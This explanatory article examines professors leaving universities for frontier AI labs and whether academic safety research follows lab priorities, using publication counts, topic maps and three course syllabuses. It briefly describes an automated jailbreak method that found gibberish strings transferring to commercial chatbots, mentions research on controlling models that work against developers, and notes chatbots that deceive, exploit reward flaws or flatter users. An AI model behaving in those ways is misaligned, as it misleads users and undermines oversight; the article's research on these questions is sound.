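Duvenaud's contacts now extend beyond Toronto's computer science department. He helps lead the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported his first post-AGI workshop, and is a director of the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity. He also advises AVERI, an organization that wants independent auditors to check frontier labs' safety claims. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, lists him on its team page, which doesn't describe his work there.

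His year of testing models at Anthropic is probably most useful to AVERI, because an auditor needs to know how a company tests its own models and where those tests could fail. It is less directly relevant to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society as a whole.

His outside work began before Anthropic. He co-founded the Vector Institute, which opened in 2017, and has advised Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. His students would have had a good network without the sabbatical, though with fewer people who work on safety.

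### The departures of 2026

Many more professors left for AI companies in 2026, and more of them came from outside computer science. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal in July and told reporters minutes later that he would soon join OpenAI's safety division. He is on leave from the university, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). He is at least the third Toronto professor to take a safety role at a frontier lab, after Grosse and Duvenaud. Jelani Nelson, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on algorithms for very large datasets, took leave to go to Anthropic.

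Labs also hired economists. Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, all on leave from their universities. Jones was therefore both a Stanford professor and a frontier lab employee when he spoke to Barak's Harvard class in October 2026, so the class did not get an outside view of the economy from him, despite his university title.

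Other moves had no obvious connection to safety roles. Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta in July, and Bo Li left the University of Illinois for Meta the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. According to 张, it wasn't clear whether Koyejo would keep teaching.

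The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies in a rough count, 爱范儿 reports. The count isn't limited to people in safety. Some of the professors may still teach, as Grosse and Barak do.

Students told The Atlantic that some courses had suddenly stopped because the professor was on leave at an AI company. Students may therefore lose an existing course before a professor's leave eventually leads to a new one on AI safety. Doctoral students can also lose help with their research and a supervisor who knows them well enough to write a useful recommendation.

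### Do people now move mainly one way?

More established professors are moving to the companies than from them. A Becker Friedman Institute study of 42,000 AI researchers found that 70% of those who had left universities earlier stayed in industry, which suggests that many of these professors won't come back. The study also found that industry's share of the researchers grew from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

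Departures to industry also became more frequent. About 2.2% of the academics in the study left each year before the rise, compared with 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, the annual rate rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, about 29% of young researchers would leave within five years.

These figures can't be applied directly to Tsimerman or Nelson. The study's academics include doctoral students and adjunct teachers as well as professors, so someone who finishes a doctorate and takes a job at Google counts as leaving academia. The data also stop in 2021, before any of the safety roles discussed here began.

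The study found that the arrangement Grosse and Barak have became somewhat more common. The share of AI academics with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–16 to 11.5% in 2017–21, while it stayed flat among scientists in general. The share of AI academics' earnings that came from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The true numbers are probably higher because the payroll records usually miss contractors. Someone on the terms Aaronson had at OpenAI might not have been recorded as having a second employer.

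A leave can become permanent. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at the University of Illinois who was on leave at Anthropic, had decided to resign from the university and stay at the company. Gonzalez expects most of his own colleagues to do the same. Levinstein's case alone doesn't prove him right, though Bowman took the same path.

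Professors who return could bring back experience and contacts, but they may not be free to use all the research they did at the companies. Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political group that Anthropic helps fund, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies.

The 2026 AI Index found that the recent increase in new doctorates in the United States and Canada had gone into academic jobs, not industry, according to Ruff. The finding covers only the increase, so it doesn't show that most new graduates stay in academia, but it does mean that the figures for 2022 may exaggerate how many leave now. Professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether companies' large offers to new graduates amounted to a brain drain, and some saw universities as a healthy part of a booming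 job market.

Some academics have refused to join the labs. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote in May 2026 that he would never work for a big technology company. A friend who worked in Congress had told him that lawmakers preferred experts with some tie to industry. That preference gives academics a reason to take a lab post besides money and computers.

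Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas made a similar choice, which they explain in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026). They write that lab staff have models months ahead of the public ones, and that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated among them. They worry that society will lack the expertise to govern what the labs build if too many professors and students leave universities. Professors who return from the labs would help with this problem, if enough of them do so.

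## Whether academic safety research came to mirror lab priorities

Some critics worry that academic safety research is coming to mirror the labs' priorities in its topics, methods or test models. A university could keep all its safety researchers and still lose its independence if they studied only what interested the labs. Professors who have worked at a lab are one obvious way for those priorities to reach a campus.

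The charge that academic safety research came to mirror lab priorities is easier to check in parts. One can compare the topics of academic and lab papers, see which side published on a topic first, and note whose models the academics tested. One can also check who funded and co-wrote the work, and look for questions that neither side studies. All of these measures can mislead. A paper that criticizes a lab's method has the same topic as one that praises it, and academics may test a company's model simply because millions of people use it.

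No published study seems to separate professors who have held lab roles from other academics. Existing counts compare companies with universities as a whole, so they can show how similar the two are but not whether returning professors affected that similarity.

### Industry's share of AI research

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known count of industry's role in AI research in *Science* in 2023. It covers AI in general, not safety specifically, and its data end before ChatGPT. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarizes the researchers' argument that companies increasingly dominate the computing power, data and skilled researchers the field depends on. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010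 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that academics were getting priced out.

For decades, universities and companies divided AI research between them, and a few firms have begun to erase that division, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. But these figures show who had the means to do research, not who chose the questions. A doctoral student who spends a summer at Google and publishes with a colleague there adds to the 38%, even if the idea was the student's.

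The figure also depends heavily on which papers one counts. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists an earlier count by Färber and Tampakis of about 72,000 papers by universities alone, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 by companies alone. Only about 7% of these papers have a company author. Companies probably concentrate on the leading conferences, which would explain much of the difference.

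*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers and cited the rest less. This suggests that company-funded researchers were paying less attention to everyone else, which is a different problem from everyone else copying them. Still, it gives academics who want the companies' attention a reason to work on the companies' topics.

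### What the labs' safety papers are about

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts 80 safety papers by topic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The study includes papers that were on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation.

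Fifty of the 80 papers were on two topics, with 31 on better ways to train models with human feedback and 19 on mechanistic interpretability. Ten were about making models behave well on unusual inputs, and nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one involved building a misbehaving model to study it. None were about the risks of many AIs interacting, or about controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

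Delaney and colleagues' map provides a list of topics to compare with academic work, but it can't show mirroring by itself because they didn't count university papers. It also leaves out anything the companies kept private. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more on three of the neglected topics: deliberately misbehaving models, interactions among AIs, and systems designed from the start to be safe. They thought these might progress slowly without outside help. If academics were mirroring the labs, they would neglect these topics too.

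The timing of research on control, one of the two topics with no lab papers, doesn't fit the idea that outsiders follow the labs. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published a well-known paper on it in December 2023. Delaney and colleagues found no lab papers on it up to July 2024, though their rules could have missed a joint paper with an outside first author. Duvenaud, whose 2025 Toronto lecture was to cover control, may well have brought the topic back from his sabbatical at Anthropic, but it didn't start there.

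Interpretability is the labs' second most popular topic, but a professor could choose it for reasons unrelated to the labs. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may suit universities particularly well, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and can publish the results easily. Duvenaud's current work on gradual disempowerment, by contrast, fits none of the 11 categories on the map, which covers only technical research.

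### How company and university papers differ

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) directly compared research from companies and universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study split credit among the institutions by number of authors.

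The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and with testing models before release. In research on ethics and bias, most citations went to work from universities. This is some evidence that academic research did not come to mirror the companies' priorities, because academics kept working on a subject that the companies had largely dropped.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on risks that arise once people use a model. The table gives their counts after the adjustment for authorship, with each count as a share of that side's papers on generative AI.

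| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Universities devoted nearly three times as large a share of their papers to misinformation and medicine as the companies did. But both devoted the same tiny share to the persuasive and addictive qualities of chatbots, and neither had a paper on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. A company may lose money if it finds that its product is addictive. Tenured professors don't have that reason to avoid the question, so this is the most worrying result in the study for anyone who counts on universities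 to examine what companies would rather not.

Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limited access to data. The companies have the records of what people ask chatbots and what happens next, while outsiders rely on press reports and a few public collections of conversations. Companies that do give academics access often restrict what they can see and require approval before publication.

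The numbers are rough because an OpenAI model sorted the papers into categories from their titles and abstracts, and a keyword search will miss a paper that describes flattery in other words. The definition of alignment included making a model more helpful, so some of the companies' research counted as safety is also ordinary product development. The researchers belong to a project that campaigns for companies to disclose more, and their recommendations match that aim.

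The method Strauss and colleagues used is also particularly bad at showing what professors with two posts do. They assigned each author only one affiliation and gave institutions in the study priority over those outside it. Neither Toronto nor Harvard was among the six universities, so on any paper listing both employers, Grosse would count as an Anthropic author and Barak as an OpenAI author. They report "surprisingly little" co-authorship between companies and universities, but their method would miss some of it.

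Companies had far more influence than their number of papers suggests. Their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with less than 2% for a university paper. Citations don't necessarily show agreement, though, since anyone who writes about GPT-4 will probably cite OpenAI's description of it, even if they think OpenAI should never have released it.

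### Three courses compared

If working at a lab pulls a professor toward lab priorities, Barak's 2025 course at Harvard should have drawn more on lab work than similar courses by professors without lab jobs. Two courses are close enough in time and subject to compare: Henderson's *COS 598A* at Princeton (2025) and Niekum's *CS 690S* at UMass Amherst (2026). Neither professor has a known post at a frontier lab, but an OpenAI grant helped pay for the Princeton paper Henderson co-wrote on the first few tokens of a model's answer.

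Harvard's schedule marks nine works as required reading, all for two of the 13 meetings. University groups led none of them. Five were the company papers for the lecture on training, and three of those came from frontier labs. The other four, on how fast AI might improve itself, came from the research group Epoch AI and from Tom Davidson and colleagues. Davidson's was a talk given at Anthropic.

Henderson offered long lists of suggested papers, and students chose from them for debates and written responses. The table shows four weeks of his course. A work counts as a lab's if its first author worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind (or at DeepMind before it merged with Google's other AI group) when the work came out.

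| Princeton week | Suggested works | From a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and human feedback | 18 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks and misuse | 9 | 2 |
| Interactions among AIs | 11 | 2 |
| Liability and concentrated power | 8 | 0 |

The labs' share depended much more on the subject than on the professor. Labs produced more than half of the works on human feedback, which is also the topic they published most on in Delaney and colleagues' map. Henderson gave a week to interactions among AIs, a topic on which the map has no lab papers. The two lab works he found for that week were about how AIs learn to use tools or communicate in groups, not specifically about safety. On interpretability, a little under half of his 32 suggestions came from labs, and most of the rest from nonprofits and independent researchers.

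The courses also had some lab papers in common. Harvard's course required three papers from frontier labs. Two of them, on learning from human feedback and on Anthropic's written "constitution" for its models, were also on Henderson's lists. Barak himself told Henderson's students about the third, on deliberative alignment.

The comparison for UMass covers only topics. Of Niekum's 23 lectures after the introduction, the first ten were mostly on the older robotics topics, and the next six were on learning from human or AI feedback and other signals about what people want. All three courses covered feedback, jailbreaks and interpretability, and dealt in some way with models that deceive people or exploit flaws in their rewards.

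Barak's course was the only one of the three with a full meeting on emotional reliance and persuasion, a subject that Strauss and colleagues found almost nobody studying. He also spent a meeting on military uses and surveillance. If the courses simply mirrored lab priorities, Barak, an OpenAI employee, would have been the least likely of the three to cover these subjects. His guest list did lean toward the labs, however, especially on economics. Henderson's economics readings, by contrast, combined Anthropic's Economic Index with several papers by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

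How students used the readings may matter more than where the readings came from. In Princeton's debates, one student presented a paper, two criticized it and two defended it, and the class scored the paper before and after the debate. UMass students had to name at least one strength and one weakness of every reading. Both courses therefore exposed lab papers to criticism. The Harvard student who complained that the course treated industry work as gospel wanted more of this kind of argument.

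Three syllabuses are enough to show that a professor can teach from lab papers without a lab job. How much Barak's job changed his course is unknown, because there is no version of it from before he joined OpenAI. The syllabuses are also hard to compare, because they come from different semesters and required reading isn't the same as a long list of options. A reading list is also weak evidence of what a professor researches.

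### The case that money, access and careers set the agenda

Companies could influence academic research without telling anyone what to study. For example, a doctoral student who might want to work at Anthropic has a reason to choose a project on interpretability over one on how chatbots keep lonely people talking, because the interpretability project would also serve as a work sample.

Stephen Casper told Tiku that merely knowing the companies are hiring can restrict what academics study and what policies they recommend, and that most people on his old floor at MIT had at least a vague idea of working for Anthropic someday. If he is right, the effect reaches far more people than the few professors who take a leave. Records of funding or employment would show almost none of it, because most of the people affected have never received anything from a lab.

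The researchers under the most pressure to leave for industry may also be those with the most influence on their field's future. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. According to the model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Schneier and Sanders worry that such departures threaten universities' role in providing "independent critique and ethical scrutiny".

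Relying on a lab's data can shape academic research even if the lab applies no pressure. Before leaving OpenAI in May 2026, Pamela Mishkin led its economic research for a time and pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. But when policymakers approached her at a summit in India, she had to explain that these data would give them only a partial picture. A worker's conversations with a chatbot don't show whether the employer is about to replace the worker with an AI agent. Academics who depend on a company's usage data will naturally study how people use chatbots, and they could end up saying little about who loses a job.

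Labs are ahead of universities in speed as well as data. Chandar and Frazier, who chose not to work at the labs, cite OpenAI's figures in Frazier's Lawfare article. For the median researcher at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower". An academic who can't work at that pace might want to join a lab's project, but might also sensibly choose a question the lab isn't working on. The gap could therefore reduce mirroring as well as increase it.

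AI professors more generally are having to adjust, according to *AI professors are negotiating the new realities of academic research*, an August 2026 issue of MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter, The Algorithm. Its writer had attended a gathering in Mountain View, California, before the issue came out.

The evidence for this position is limited to motives. Casper and others describe good reasons for academics to follow the labs, but nobody has measured how many changed their topic for those reasons. Safety researchers at universities may also be falling behind the labs instead of following them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do this research themselves because they can move faster. If so, the main danger is that academic work will matter less, whatever its topics.

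### The case that the same models raise the same problems

Another explanation is that academics and lab researchers study the same problems because they study the same models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They developed the strings on small open models, but many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The labs cared about jailbreaks too, but academics could see the problem for themselves by using the chatbots.

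Some academic safety research developed independently of the labs. The Maryland group built its watermark without Aaronson's formula, and Grosse's group was studying influence functions before his work with Anthropic. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work showing that joint projects give companies the latest academic knowledge and academics a view of real-world problems, which may suggest new research. For example, a professor who learns at a lab that a method fails on large models can bring back a better research question by working on how to fix it.

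Academic and lab priorities may also be similar because they have a common origin. Strauss and colleagues trace much alignment research to philosophers and writers who worried about human extinction, and say this outlook spread through the companies and eventually reached academia by way of centers at Berkeley and Stanford. They disapprove of the result because they think it draws attention away from current harms. If their history is right, a professor and a lab could have the same priorities without either having copied the other.

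The models' problems alone don't easily explain which topics researchers neglected. The chatbots that people can jailbreak also flatter their users and give them medical advice, so if those problems alone decided what researchers studied, both universities and labs should have written much more about flattery by 2025. The lack of user data is probably part of the reason, since a researcher can test a jailbreak alone in an afternoon but may need months of records to study dependence. Academics with their own computers and time still can't study what the companies won't let them see, so the argument that access shapes academic research still holds even if most of the topics they share with labs can be explained without lab influence.

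### Universities as testers of lab results

The head teaching assistant of Harvard's course came away with a different idea, that academics should follow up on safety papers by finding out when the methods stop working and how narrow the claims are. Many of these papers report, in effect, that the researchers tried something and it worked. They can be valuable, but they often leave out those limits.

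Universities have advantages in testing safety methods. Once a company finds a method that works, it has a product to release and little reason to spend another six months trying to break the method. A student can do that as part of a degree, often without secret data or a large budget. Barak's students did something like it when they found that a model's ability to detect tampering with its internal workings depended on the wording of the prompt, which is useful to know before anyone relies on a model's reports about itself.

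If academics took this advice, their topics would almost necessarily match the labs' topics. Counting topics would then make critics of the labs look like followers. To distinguish them, someone would have to read the papers and record whether they confirmed, limited or contradicted the labs' claims.

Academics who test the labs' findings still let the labs choose the questions. If no lab has published a study of chatbot addiction, for example, they have none to replicate. A company can also dispute results from small models, because a method that fails on a model with eight billion weights may work on one a hundred times larger. Conferences tend to reward new methods, so a student who spends a year confirming someone else's result may gain little for their career. Barak's students got course credit for their replications, but most researchers don't.

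More open models would help with some of this. Schneier and Sanders praise Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center built and released with its training data and a record of its development. Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training data, so a student can test how Llama behaves but can't fully check claims about which texts made it behave that way. Apertus would allow such checks. However, it isn't meant to compete with the labs' best models, and some dangerous behavior may appear only in those models.

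### What evidence would separate these views

The most direct test would compare how professors' papers changed after a lab role with how papers by similar professors who stayed on campus changed over the same period. Suppose 20% of each group's papers covered the labs' main safety topics beforehand, and the share later rose to 60% for those who went and 50% for those who stayed. The lab role would then account for about 10 points of the 40-point rise, and the other 30 would have happened anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* lists a 2024 study that applied it to 1,444 fellows of the ACM, the main professional society for computing.

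With only four well-documented professors, the result would be very uncertain. Professors who go to labs may also have been changing direction already, as Grosse perhaps was. Comparing the two groups in the years just before the lab role would help show whether they were already moving apart.

A grant program would allow a larger test. Some applicants for OpenAI's 2023 safety grants must have narrowly won and others narrowly lost. If the winners moved toward OpenAI's topics and stayed there after the money ran out, while the losers didn't, that would be good evidence that funding shapes research. If both groups worked on much the same topics, that would favor the view that researchers choose topics in response to the models themselves. The test would need OpenAI's cooperation, because only OpenAI has the full list of applicants.

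Lack of access to data would be the easiest explanation to test by experiment. A company could give randomly selected qualified academics safe access to records of chatbot use, without keeping any right to block their papers, while the others used only public data. If the first group started publishing on persuasion and dependence, lack of access had been holding them back. If they kept writing about jailbreaks and interpretability, their own interests or career plans would be more likely explanations.
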